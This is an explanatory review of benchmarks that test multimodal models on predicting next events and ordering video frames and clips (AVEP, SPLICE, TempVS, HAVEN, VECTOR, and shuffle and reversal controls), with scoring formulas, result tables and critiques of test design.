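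### AVEP: naming the next event

AVEP, the test from *EventFormer*, has no answer choices. It uses about 35,000 videos from films, film recaps and first-person kitchen recordings. A clip shows about 12 seconds of earlier events on average, and a gap of at least 20 frames keeps the start of the next event out of view.

For the zero-shot tests, Su and colleagues gave each model the clip, the list of 2,284 verbs and a list of the people and objects in the video. The model had to pick the five most likely verbs and then the participants. The lists restrict its answers, but a random guess at the verb would still be right less than 0.1% of the time.

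The table shows results for third-person videos. F1 combines the share of the model's chosen participants that are correct with the share of correct participants that it chose. In the last column, participants count only if the verb is correct too.

| Solver | First verb right (%) | Right verb among five (%) | Participants (F1) | Participants with right verb (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 6.3 | 10.3 | 43.2 | 3.4 |
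| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.0 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 1.2 |
| People | 38.5 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 24.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was nearly as good as people at choosing the participants, but it almost never put the right verb first. Su and colleagues attribute the good participant scores to visual recognition. The people and objects in the next event have usually appeared already, so a model can choose many of them correctly by identifying who and what is in the clip. Choosing the verb depends more on predicting what will happen next.

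*Video-CoE* repeated the test with seven untrained models, which got between 5.1% and 10.2% of the verbs right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 8.0%, four times its earlier score, which shows how much the result depends on the test set-up. Neither results table includes the score for always naming the most common verb. That would be a more useful baseline than random guessing, and some of the models might not beat it.

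People got only 38.5% of the verbs right, so it is better to compare the models' scores with theirs than with the much higher scores on FutureBench. The gap between models and people is large, but it may be somewhat inflated because the human participants received "reference options" as well as the vocabulary, which may have narrowed their choice.

In one of Su and colleagues' examples, their own trained system predicted the right verb but the wrong person and instrument. A man in a plaid shirt opens a door, a woman in a black coat reaches for a drum set, she smiles at a man in a white shirt, and the man in the plaid shirt plays the guitar. Next, the woman plays the drums. The system predicted that the man in the white shirt would play the guitar, missing the clue that the woman had already reached for the drums.

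### TwiFF-Bench: a model judges free answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TwiFF (Think With Future Frames)*, removed the lists as well. TwiFF-Bench has 1,078 questions about YouTube clips. The model sees an early frame, then gives its reasoning and answer in its own words. GPT-5.1 compares these with a reference answer and reference reasoning, both derived from what happened later in the video, and scores the reasoning and the answer separately from 0 to 5.

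Liu and colleagues classify only 15.6% of the questions, or about 168, as predictive. Another 71.2% are instructional, about the steps of activities such as cooking or assembling something. The remaining 13.2% concern camera movement, for example how the camera should move to emphasise a conversation. A model could answer that film-making question well without knowing anything about what the characters will do next.

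The answer to even a predictive question can be easy to guess. In one question, a motorcyclist leans into a bend, and the model must predict whether the rider will keep control. The correct answer is yes, but motorcyclists keep control on almost every bend, so answering correctly is weak evidence that the model judged the motorcycle's angle.

Jiang and colleagues report the following scores for models without training on this kind of data:

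| Model | Reasoning (0–5) | Answer (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.46 | 1.63 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.35 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.75 | 2.14 |

Special training has raised the average of the two scores to 3.04. All ten models and versions in Jiang and colleagues' comparison scored higher for reasoning than for the answer. This could be because models often describe a sensible future that differs from the one in the video, or because GPT-5.1 grades reasoning more leniently, since Liu and colleagues instructed it to assess logical coherence and plausibility as well as agreement with the facts. The published averages combine all three types of question, so they do not show how well any model forecasts events.

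### Several futures are plausible, but one counts as right

Su and colleagues' instructions for AVEP include a sample conversation about a clip in which one woman takes a pregnancy test from another. The model predicts that the women might react, talk, cry, hug or leave. All five are reasonable, and even a viewer with perfect knowledge of human behaviour could not be sure which comes next. "Hug" still counts as wrong if the film cuts to one of the women leaving.

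This puts a limit on accuracy. Let P(e | clip) be the probability that event e follows, given everything the clip shows. The best strategy is to name the most probable event every time, and the highest score anyone can expect is then

best possible accuracy = average over clips of maxₑ P(e | clip)

Suppose after a child leans towards her birthday candles, she blows them out in 70% of cases, a sibling does it first in 20%, and an adult stops her in 10%. Even a perfect forecaster would be right only 70% of the time. Nobody knows this limit for any of the four tests. People score 38.5% on AVEP, which suggests the limit is low there, although some of their errors may come from choosing a different verb with a similar meaning.

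Each test has its own way of limiting the problem, and each way has a cost.

| Test | What makes an answer right | How the test limits other plausible answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEP | People find it more likely | Only two options, and most judges must agree | Rewards the expected event even if something else happened |
| FutureBench | It happened in the video | The question states how the video ends | The model no longer has to forecast the ending |
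| AVEP | It happened next in the video | Five guesses in one version of the score | One guess is often wrong even for people |
| TwiFF-Bench | GPT-5.1 finds it close to what happened | People removed "overly open-ended" items | Fewer items with an uncertain future |

The anchor in FutureBench, a stated ending that narrows the plausible answers, is a sensible idea. Wang and colleagues discuss a basketball game in which a team has just stopped an attack with under two minutes left. The players might attack quickly or slow the game down, or the coach might call a timeout. If the question adds that the video ends with the players gathered around their coach, the timeout becomes much more likely. But the model then has to explain how a known ending came about, whereas a person watching a live game doesn't know the ending.

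Removing uncertain items leaves those where most people would expect the same thing to happen next, and script knowledge works best on these items. VLEP filters this way by requiring agreement, and TwiFF-Bench does so by removing open-ended items. This filtering makes the answer keys cleaner, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a model followed the clip or named the usual next step.

Chen and colleagues' results on another test, NEPBench, suggest that the type of activity matters too. They cite the VLEP paper as the test's source, but the clips come from three other collections: Charades (everyday activities at home), VidSitu (films) and YouCook2 (cooking). Six of the eight models that Chen and colleagues hadn't trained did best on the cooking videos. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 64.5% on cooking, 41.1% on films and 35.6% on home activities. This pattern fits Lei and colleagues'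 reason for leaving instructional videos out of VLEP. It isn't conclusive, because the questions for the three collections may differ in other ways, and Chen and colleagues report no text-only or human scores for them.

A test could account for uncertainty by asking the model for probabilities. Suppose one model gives the three outcomes at the birthday party their true chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, while another gives a 100% chance that the child will blow out the candles. Both rank the same event as most likely, so both have an accuracy of 70%. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for the event that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On average, the first model would score 0.46 and the second 0.60, because the first also gives the less likely outcomes their true chances.

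The Brier score needs only the actual outcome of each clip, but testers have to list the possible outcomes in advance. To make a good list, they could stop each clip, ask many people what might happen next, and group answers that mean the same thing. The spread of those answers would also show which clips have an obvious continuation.

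## Tests that ask for the right order of shuffled images or clips

In an ordering test, a model gets shuffled pictures of a sequence of events and has to restore their original order. The pictures show every event, so the model doesn't have to choose among several plausible futures, but it can still put familiar steps in their usual order without checking what came first in the video. Even so, an ordering test measures a model's understanding of order better than most video tests do. In *What Happens When* (2025), two versions of the model LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine existing video tests when the frames came in random order.

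### How to score an order

Suppose five photos of a birthday party show, in order, guests arriving (A), guests singing (B), the child blowing out the candles (C), someone cutting the cake (D) and the child unwrapping presents (E). A model that answers BCDEA puts the arrival last but the other four photos in the right order.

This answer scores 0 on exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect order. It also scores 0 on position accuracy, the share of photos in their correct place, because moving A to the end shifted the other four photos by one place. Yet six of the ten pairs of photos are in the right order (BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE), and the four wrong pairs all involve A.

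Kendall's τ turns the count of pairs into a score between −1 and 1:

τ = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs

For BCDEA, τ is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. A perfect order scores 1, an exact reversal scores −1, and guessing averages 0. Spearman's ρ has the same range but depends on how far each item is from its correct place. If d is that distance and n the number of items, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

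In BCDEA, A is four places off and each of the other photos is one place off, so the sum of d² is 20 and ρ is 0. Another measure, the longest common subsequence (LCS), is the largest share of items in the right order relative to one another. Here those items are B, C, D and E, so the LCS is 80%.

| Answer (true order ABCDE) | Exact match | Position | Pairs right | τ | ρ | LCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
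| ABCED | 0 | 60% | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% |
| BCDEA | 0 | 0% | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 80% |
| EDCBA | 0 | 20% | 0 of 10 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 20% |
| Guessing, on average | 0.8% | 20% | 5 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56% |

The reversed order scores higher than BCDEA on position accuracy only because C stays in the middle. An LCS of 56% is no better than random guessing.

Scores also depend on how a test handles unreadable answers, since small models often fail to write out an order in the required form. *Chronological Blindness* (Goswami and Deep, 2026) gives such an answer a τ of 0, the average for random guessing. Under exact match it counts as wrong, so a model that can't follow the format can score below chance.

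### SPLICE: putting the steps of a task in order

For *Can you SPLICE it together?*, Ballout, Wilfred and colleagues (2025) cut 3,381 instructional videos into 11,423 clips, each showing one step. The videos come from COIN, a collection covering 180 tasks, where people had already marked the start and end of each step. In one video, someone cuts oranges, juices them, filters the juice and serves it. The model receives a video's clips in random order and has to put them back in the original order.

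There are n! ways to order n clips (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so a guess is right with probability 1/n!. The chance level for the whole test follows from the number of videos of each length:

| Clips | Videos | Chance of guessing the order | Videos expected right by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,020 | 1/2 | 510.0 |
| 3 | 1,026 | 1/6 | 171.0 |
| 4 | 734 | 1/24 | 30.6 |
| 5 | 333 | 1/120 | 2.8 |
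| 6 | 172 | 1/720 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 96 | 1/5,040 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to about 714.6 videos, or 21.1% of the 3,381, which is the expected score from random guessing. Most of that comes from the two-clip videos. A model that ordered all of those correctly and guessed the rest would score 36.2%, which is a useful baseline for comparing the exact-match percentages below.

| Solver | Video only | Captions only | Video and captions |
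|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 22.6 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 29.0 | 47.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 29.9 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.9 | 33.2 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.1 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
| People | 84.9 | Not tested | 83.3 |

From video alone, none of the four open models reached 36.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better but was still 34 points behind people.

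The human scores come from four of the paper's authors, who also decided which videos to keep. They started with 3,600 videos and dropped 219 that both people assigned to them had independently marked as inconclusive, for instance because several clips showed the same unbroken series of chest compressions. Dropping these videos raised the human score, but not by much, since the authors would still have scored 79.7% if they had got all 219 wrong. They did not know the original order, and each of them saw a given video either with or without captions, but not both. They may well have been more careful than paid strangers would be, but they still put 57 of the 96 seven-clip videos in the wrong order.

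### Why captions helped models but not people

People wrote the captions, which describe each step in about five words on average. Adding them raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 18 points and Qwen2-VL-72B's by 27, while the human score hardly changed. Ballout and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on knowledge from language than on visual understanding. But the models may have failed to recognise what the clips show. A caption saying that someone is pulling a toner cartridge out of a printer would help a model that had recognised only hands and grey plastic, but it adds nothing for a person who can already see what is happening.

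Results from the two Qwen models support the idea that weak perception is the problem. The models share a vision encoder, the component that converts pictures into a form the language model can use, but their language models differ greatly in size. They score about the same from video alone, but from captions alone the larger model scores 54.0% and the smaller one 33.2%. The larger model is evidently better at working out the order of such steps, but this helps little when it has to identify the steps from video.

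Reliance on language describes InternVL2.5-78B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B at least as well. Adding the video to the captions raised their scores by less than one point, so they made almost no use of the clips once they had text. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 17 points from the same addition, which means it was combining video and captions.

Both explanations involve script knowledge. A caption can only help with the order if the model knows where the step usually comes, and instructional videos mostly follow the usual order. *Comprehensive Instructional Video Analysis* (2020), a paper on COIN, describes a method that uses how steps in such videos depend on their order. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 54.0% without seeing any clips, which gives an idea of how well a model can do by relying on the usual order. Videos with an unusual order of steps would show whether a model also uses what the clips show to work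 out the order.

Scores also depend on how familiar the task is. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly ordered 59.7% of videos of everyday tasks, but only 47.0% of videos of specialised tasks, such as drawing blood. People's scores fell less, from 85.4% to 80.0%.

### Making things and replacing things

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.4% on the 765 videos in which someone makes something, such as ice cream or a bed, and 32.1% on the 844 in which someone changes or replaces something. Videos in the two groups have nearly the same number of clips on average, and people did about equally well on both (86.0% and 85.0%). Qwen2-VL-72B scored 36.9% on the "make" videos and 20.4% on the "change or replace" videos, where guessing would give 18.0%.

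Ballout and colleagues conclude that models are better at causal reasoning, which they think making things requires, than at "contextual" reasoning about how a procedure fits together. A simpler explanation is that models sort clips by visible progress. When someone makes bread, each step changes how the ingredients look, so the pictures show how far the work has got. When someone replaces a toner cartridge, the printer's door is closed at both the start and the end. A model that relies on visible progress will do well on the bread and badly on the printer, regardless of what it knows about causes. Separate scores for the two groups with captions would help to decide between these explanations, but Ballout and colleagues analysed the groups only with video.

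The models' mistakes also suggest that they rely on appearance, placing clips that look alike side by side. In videos of replacing parts in electrical appliances, with at least four clips, Gemini 2.0 Flash put the first and last clips next to each other 57.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for people. Ballout and colleagues give 27.3% as the chance rate, which is too low. In a random order of n clips, two particular clips are neighbours with probability 2/n, which is 50% for four clips and 29% for seven. With SPLICE's overall mix of lengths, the average would be about 44%. The tendency is therefore probably real, but considerably weaker than the published comparison suggests.

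Gemini 2.0 Flash also put the first clip somewhere before the last about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could thus distinguish the earlier closed door from the later one to some extent, even when it failed to put the replacement between them.

### TempVS: stories without a script

In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the help that scripts provide. Their test, TempVS, uses 2,085 picture sequences from cartoons, films and the VIST photo albums, chosen so that no event is easy to predict from the ones before it. For example, knowing the usual order of events at a barbecue doesn't help a model place the kangaroo in a story where a family lights a fire, Grandpa turns the hot dogs, a boy tries to pet a kangaroo, and there are hot marshmallows to eat.

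TempVS has three main tests:

- **Event relations.** The model sees the pictures in order and judges whether a statement about two or three events is true, such as "Grandpa turned the hot dogs before the boy tried to pet a kangaroo".
- **Sentence ordering.** The pictures are in order, the sentences are scrambled, and the model picks the right order of the sentences from five options.
- **Image ordering.** The text is in order, the pictures are scrambled, and the model picks the right order of the pictures from five options.

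Each main test comes with grounding checks, in which the model must pick the picture that matches a description. The ordering tests come in two versions, one with the original captions and one with short event descriptions that GPT-4 extracted from them. Song and colleagues tested 38 models, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 78 billion parameters. They also recruited 36 people online, who answered questions on 280 sequences.

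| Test | Chance (%) | Best model | Its score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-event relations | 50 | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 60.3 | 82.5 |
| Three-event relations | 50 | GPT-4o | 64.5 | 81.6 |
| Ordering event descriptions | 20 | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Ordering captions | 20 | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Ordering images from event descriptions | 20 | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 41.0 | 79.1 |
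| Ordering images from captions | 20 | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 53.8 | 77.9 |

Each human score for ordering is based on only 40 sequences, so the three-point gap on captions could easily be due to chance. The 24-point gap on ordering images from captions is too large to be explained that way.

The high scores on sentence ordering do not mean that a model worked out the whole sequence, because the four wrong options are random shuffles and most contain obvious errors. Matching just two of the five sentences to their pictures is enough to rule out all four wrong options about 84% of the time. The same shortcut is available when the pictures are scrambled instead, but the models did far worse on that task. The text there already gives the order of events, so the difficulty may be keeping track of the scrambled pictures and their labels.

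Song and colleagues also removed most of the questions that could be answered from the wording alone. They gave the relation and sentence-ordering questions to three language models without the pictures and dropped every question that at least two of them got right. Those three models therefore average at most 33% on the remaining questions. A multimodal model with the same language biases could score well below 50% on the true-or-false questions, which may be why Janus-Pro-7B scored 35.1% on two-event relations. For the same reason, a score of 60.3% is better than it looks when compared with 50%.

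### Finding the pictures without getting the order

The grounding checks make it possible to score a model only on statements for which it found the relevant pictures. On two-event relations, GPT-4o judged 58.3% of all statements correctly, and 60.1% of those where it had matched both events to the right pictures. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO rose from 60.3% to 62.1%.

This result is strange because anyone who knows that the hot dogs are in picture 2 and the kangaroo is in picture 3 only has to compare two numbers. Matching text to images evidently does not ensure that a model knows the order of the images. The model answered the grounding questions separately, so perhaps it can find a picture when asked but doesn't do so on its own when it judges a statement.

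If that were the whole problem, telling the model to work step by step should have solved it. Song and colleagues tried this with two models:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | InternVL2.5-78B | InternVL2.5-78B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-event relations | 58.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Three-event relations | 64.5 | 63.4 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| Ordering captions | 61.5 | 81.4 | 71.1 | 85.4 |
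| Ordering images from captions | 23.0 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 47.5 |

The ordering scores rose by 9 to 20 points, but the relation scores barely changed. Grounding also mattered more for ordering in the strongest model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO. It ordered 69.7% of the image sets correctly when it could match every caption in the sequence to its picture, compared with 53.8% overall. GPT-4o's ordering accuracy was almost the same with correct matching (23.5%) as overall (23.0%).

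A bias towards answering "true" explains some of the models' trouble with relations. When a statement used "before", the five best models were right on average 67.8% of the time if it was true and 59.7% if it was false. When it listed two events in separate sentences without "before", the figures were 72.9% and 34.4%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B accepted every true three-event statement of this kind and nearly every false one. Some of the errors on lists are open to dispute, however, because a list does not strictly specify the order of events. A reader could accept "The boy petted a kangaroo. Grandpa turned the hot dogs." because both events took place.

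Models also scored higher when the text followed the order of the pictures. The five best models averaged 63.8% on statements with "before" compared with 59.6% on those with "after", and 61.0% with "then" compared with 56.7% with "earlier". Song and colleagues compare this to findings that people follow a story more easily when it reports events in the order they happened.

The models seem to have checked the order in which a statement mentions the events and given too little weight to the word "after". On true statements, "after" was almost as easy as "before", and "earlier" was slightly easier than "then". The whole disadvantage of "after" and "earlier" came from false statements. For example, "Grandpa turned the hot dogs after the boy tried to pet a kangaroo" is false, but it mentions the events in the order of the pictures, and models tended to accept it.

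### HAVEN: when descriptions are not enough

SPLICE's captions gave models most of the information they needed for the task. Shi and Zhang (2026) found nearly the opposite in *HAVEN*. Their ordering task uses shots from general online videos, averaging about 16 shots per video, and they score it with Spearman's ρ. Each multimodal model received a few frames from every shot. GPT-5.4, the text-only baseline, received a written description of each shot instead.

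| Model | Shots only (ρ) | Shots and a full description of the video (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, text only | 0.019 | Not tested |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.068 | 0.088 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.147 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.230 | 0.300 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 0.461 |

A ρ of 0.280 usually means that about 60% of the pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Shi and Zhang report no human score for this task, so it is unclear how much higher a careful viewer would score.

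HAVEN's results probably conflict with SPLICE's for several reasons, the most important being the kind of video. SPLICE uses instructional videos, in which a caption that names a step also indicates where that step usually comes. One of HAVEN's videos shows a bus in a rock tunnel, and the views of the bus have no usual order. HAVEN's shots also begin and end where the picture changes, which may not be where one event ends and another begins. In addition, a language model wrote HAVEN's shot descriptions, while people wrote SPLICE's captions. A description such as "a bus between rock walls" could fit several shots equally well, even if the frames might show how far the bus has moved.

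The frames may also allow a shortcut that text does not. HAVEN divides each video into consecutive shots, so the end of one can look almost the same as the beginning of the next, and a model could order the shots by matching these frames without understanding what happens in them. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025), which uses clip ordering to train models, trims 5% of the frames from both ends of every clip to prevent this. SPLICE's clips often have gaps between them because COIN leaves out moments that do not belong to a step.

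Even so, 0.019 is surprisingly low for a model as capable as GPT-5.4, because descriptions of opening titles or closing credits should have helped a little on videos that have them. The text-only baseline and the best multimodal score also come from different models, so the comparison is less controlled than in SPLICE, which tested the same model with and without the video.

The full description is an account of the whole video that a language model compiled from the descriptions of its shots. It largely reveals the order, so the right-hand column measures how well a model matches shots to sentences, much as image ordering in TempVS does. GPT-5.2 improved a great deal with this help, but its score of 0.461 is still far below 1.

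### Ordering scores for models from 2026

The newest commercial models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash on SPLICE, GPT-4o on TempVS, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on HAVEN. Later models have scores on similar tests, but not on the same items.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, collected Chinese internet memes with several panels, in which the joke usually depends on the order. On 868 memes with shuffled panels, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored an acceptable order 75.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 57.8%, while random orders were right 19.4% of the time. The smaller open models did much worse. InternVL3.5-8B scored only 6.1% because it tended to repeat the order it was given. On a subset of about 250 memes, it scored 92.8% when the panels were already in order and 4.8% when they were not.

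A test that leaves some items in their original order would overstate the ability of a model that copies the order it is given. GPT-5.5 scored 92.9% on panels that were already in order and 51.2% on shuffled ones. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because confirming a correct order is easier than restoring one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still did much worse on longer memes, falling from 76.7% on those with up to six panels to 24.0% on those with more. The percentages for the longer memes are consistent with a set of only 25, so the exact figure is uncertain, and an exact match is harder to achieve with every added panel. Li and colleagues report no human score for ordering. The panels often contain dialogue, so a model may be able to put them in order from the words alone.

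*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) uses screenshots of office work on a computer. The best of eight model families put three screenshots from one recording in the right order 65.1% of the time, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Here too, models often repeated the order in which they were shown the screenshots. Telling them the user's goal lowered the score by about 2 points.

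Some models can't even reliably tell a correct order from a wrong one. In *Order Matters* (2026), which shares its title with another paper, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues had models with about 7 billion parameters choose between a correct picture sequence and a faulty one, such as a recipe with two steps swapped. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), models also performed near chance at detecting out-of-order frames in sequences of up to 16, but they were better at spotting a single frame that was odd in itself.

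The leading models of late 2026 do much better on a simpler task. In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models four or six frames in their true order and asked which of two actions, such as turning on a lamp or opening a notebook, came first. When the frames showed the answer, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 97.7% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 96.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 92.0%. Script knowledge can't explain these scores, because open models given only descriptions of the two actions matched the true order 48.6% to 52.4% of the time, no better than chance.

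These scores are the clearest evidence so far that current models can identify the observed order of two events. Comparing them directly with the 60.3% on TempVS would overstate progress, because EvOrderBench is also easier. Its frames were chosen to include the moments that decide the order, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from 2025, already scored 80.9%. But reasoning now helps more. Working step by step added about 2 points to GPT-4o's score on two-event relations in TempVS, while turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.8-27B raised its ordering score in EvOrderBench from 77.0% to 95.0%.

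Feng and colleagues also removed the frames that showed which event came first, and instructed the models not to infer an order from typical routines. The remaining frames might show the lamp off and the notebook closed, then the lamp on and the notebook open. The correct answer is then "unclear". GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered correctly 96.9% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B, which had scored 88.6% when the order was visible, answered "unclear" in only 32.9% of these cases. In the lamp and notebook example, it answered that the lamp was turned on first, although the removed frames show that the notebook was opened first.

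Such answers are often right, by luck or because of slight hints. When open models picked the same action whichever letter it was given, they were right about which action came first in 58% to 84% of the unclear cases. SPLICE and TempVS always require an order, so they would give full credit for these correct answers.

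## Experiments that hide, shuffle or reverse the pictures

Most video benchmarks do not directly require a model to put events in order. To find out whether their questions depend on the pictures, or on the order of the pictures, researchers remove the pictures, keep a single frame, shuffle the frames or play them backwards, and then ask the same questions again. If the score hardly changes, the model could reach it without the missing pictures or the original order.

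### What each control can show

| What the model sees | If the score survives | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words | The words gave the answer away | Whether the model also uses the pictures when it has them |
| The words and one frame | A single moment was enough | Whether the model can follow several moments |
| All frames, shuffled | The model did not need the original order | Whether it can perceive that order |
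| All frames, reversed | The model did not need the direction of time | Whether it noticed the reversal |

Shuffling results are easy to over-interpret, because a model that still answers correctly may have perceived the order of the original video but not needed it. For example, a model might be asked whether a child blew out her birthday candles before or after someone cut the cake. One frame shows lit candles on a whole cake, another shows smoking wicks on a whole cake, and a third shows a cake with a slice missing. The model can answer from these frames in any order, because a cut cake doesn't become whole again. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, point out that physical clues of this kind survive shuffling.

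Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, give an exact condition under which a set of questions does need order:

P(M(V) | q, y = c) = P(M(V) | q, y = c′)

Here V is the clip, M(V) is its frames without their order, q is the question, y is the correct answer, and c and c′ are two possible answers. If any collection of frames is equally likely under both answers, a model that ignores order can do no better than always giving the more common answer. The simplest way to meet this condition is to pair each clip with its reversal. A car that speeds up in one version slows down in the other, and the frames are identical. The cake question does not meet this condition because its frames fit only one order.

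Small open models are weak on motion questions. The three that Luan and colleagues tested scored between 15.7% and 32.4% on the velocity and frequency questions in the TOMATO benchmark, where guessing would give 24.4%.

### How to read retained accuracy

In *What Happens When*, the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on each of nine benchmarks with the frames shuffled. On LongVideoBench they did slightly better with shuffled frames (104% and 101% of their original accuracy). They kept the least accuracy on TVBench (84% and 83%), whose designers tried to make order matter. The larger model was barely more sensitive to order than the smaller one.

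A figure like 83% makes the loss look smaller than it is, because part of any multiple-choice score comes from guessing, and shuffling can't take that part away. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions with four options and 50% when the frames are shuffled. It has kept 50/60, or 83%, of its accuracy. But guessing would give 25%, so its margin above chance has fallen from 35 points to 25, and it has kept only 71% of that:

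retained margin = (shuffled score − chance) / (original score − chance)

The difference can be much larger on a hard benchmark. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on TVBench, where guessing gives 33.3%. The model scored 49.1% with ordered frames and 40.5% with shuffled ones. Shuffling left it with 82% of its accuracy but only 46% of its margin over guessing, so more than half of that margin depended on order.

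The criticism of the other benchmarks still stands after this correction, because shuffling barely lowered scores on them. But "over 82% on all nine" combines two quite different kinds of result.

### Playing the videos backwards

Xue and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, with the frames in forward, shuffled and reversed order. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored highest of the three on TVBench. Vinoground has two parts: picking the right caption for a video and picking the right video for a caption.

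| Benchmark | Forward (%) | Shuffled (%) | Reversed (%) | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 83.0 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 0.04 |
| TemporalBench (short videos) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 0.06 |
| NExT-QA | 81.5 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 0.07 |
| PerceptionTest | 68.8 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 0.08 |
| VideoMME (short videos) | 72.3 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 0.11 |
| Vinoground, pick the video | 56.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 0.21 |
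| Vinoground, pick the caption | 61.1 | 49.5 | 38.7 | 0.41 |
| TempCompass | 73.9 | 65.2 | 57.2 | 0.46 |
| TVBench | 54.7 | 42.3 | 33.7 | 0.55 |

The last column is a measure that Xue and colleagues call the temporal divergence score, averaged over questions. Let pₖ be the probability the model gives to option k when the video runs forwards, and rₖ the probability when it runs backwards. The score for one question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

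divergence = sum over options of pₖ × log(pₖ / rₖ)

If a model gives the first of two options a probability of 90% with the pictures in either order, forward or reversed, the divergence is 0. If reversal lowers that probability to 60%, the model still picks the same answer, but the divergence is 0.23 (with natural logarithms). If reversal lowers it to 10%, the answer flips and the divergence is 1.76. The divergence therefore reflects changes in confidence even when they don't affect accuracy.

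TVBench, TempCompass and Vinoground pass on this measure, but NExT-QA fails, although it is meant to test causal and temporal reasoning. The score also depends on the models. A question that requires order will get a low score if none of the three models can distinguish a video from its reversal. Xue and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing the three models most sensitive to reversal from eight candidates.

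Emotion recognition raises the same difficulty. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, regard information about time as critical for this task, partly because some expressions last only a quarter to half a second. Yet shuffling the frames hardly changed the accuracy of the general models they tested. They take this as a sign that the models handle time poorly, though a single frame may also have been enough to recognize the emotion in many of the videos.

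### Videos whose events come in an unusual order

Shuffled frames look unlike any real video. *What Happens When* also describes a gentler change, moving whole events but keeping the frames within each one in order. In one video, someone arranges stones in a circle, lights pine needles and looks at the ashes. In the rearranged version, the ashes come first and the stones last. The researchers gave three models from 2024 a list of captions for a video's three to six events and asked them to put the events in the order they happened.

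On 534 videos from the MECD dataset, GPT-4o gave the exact order 40.8% of the time for the original videos and 2.1% for the rearranged ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 37.6% to 1.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 32.6% to 2.6%. Results were similar on 296 videos from another dataset.

The researchers then looked at the videos that a model had ordered correctly in the original version but wrongly after the change. In 78% to 93% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave the original order again, which was the usual order of events and not the one shown. The students in Bower and colleagues' memory experiment made the same kind of error when a few actions had been moved, but not when the whole list was scrambled.

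This is strong evidence that these three models relied on script knowledge, though they may have partly copied the order of the captions they were given. In the published example, the captions are already listed in the usual order. If the other items were built the same way, a model that copied the list would produce the same pattern. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always copied such lists would have scored 100% on the original videos.

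### VECTOR

To rule out script knowledge, the researchers built VECTOR, a test of 4,800 questions about artificial videos. Each video joins short clips of unrelated actions, such as swimming followed by eating spaghetti. Since these actions have no usual order, a model can learn their order only from the video. Most tasks use four clips at the easier level and eight at the harder one.

| Task | Clips | Chance (%) | People (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) |
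|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action in order | 4 | 0 | 85 | 23.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| List every action in order | 8 | 0 | 80 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 59.3 |
| Give the position of one action | 8 | 12.5 | 85 | 20.7 | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| Find the clip that breaks a repeating pattern | 9 | 11.1 | 85 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

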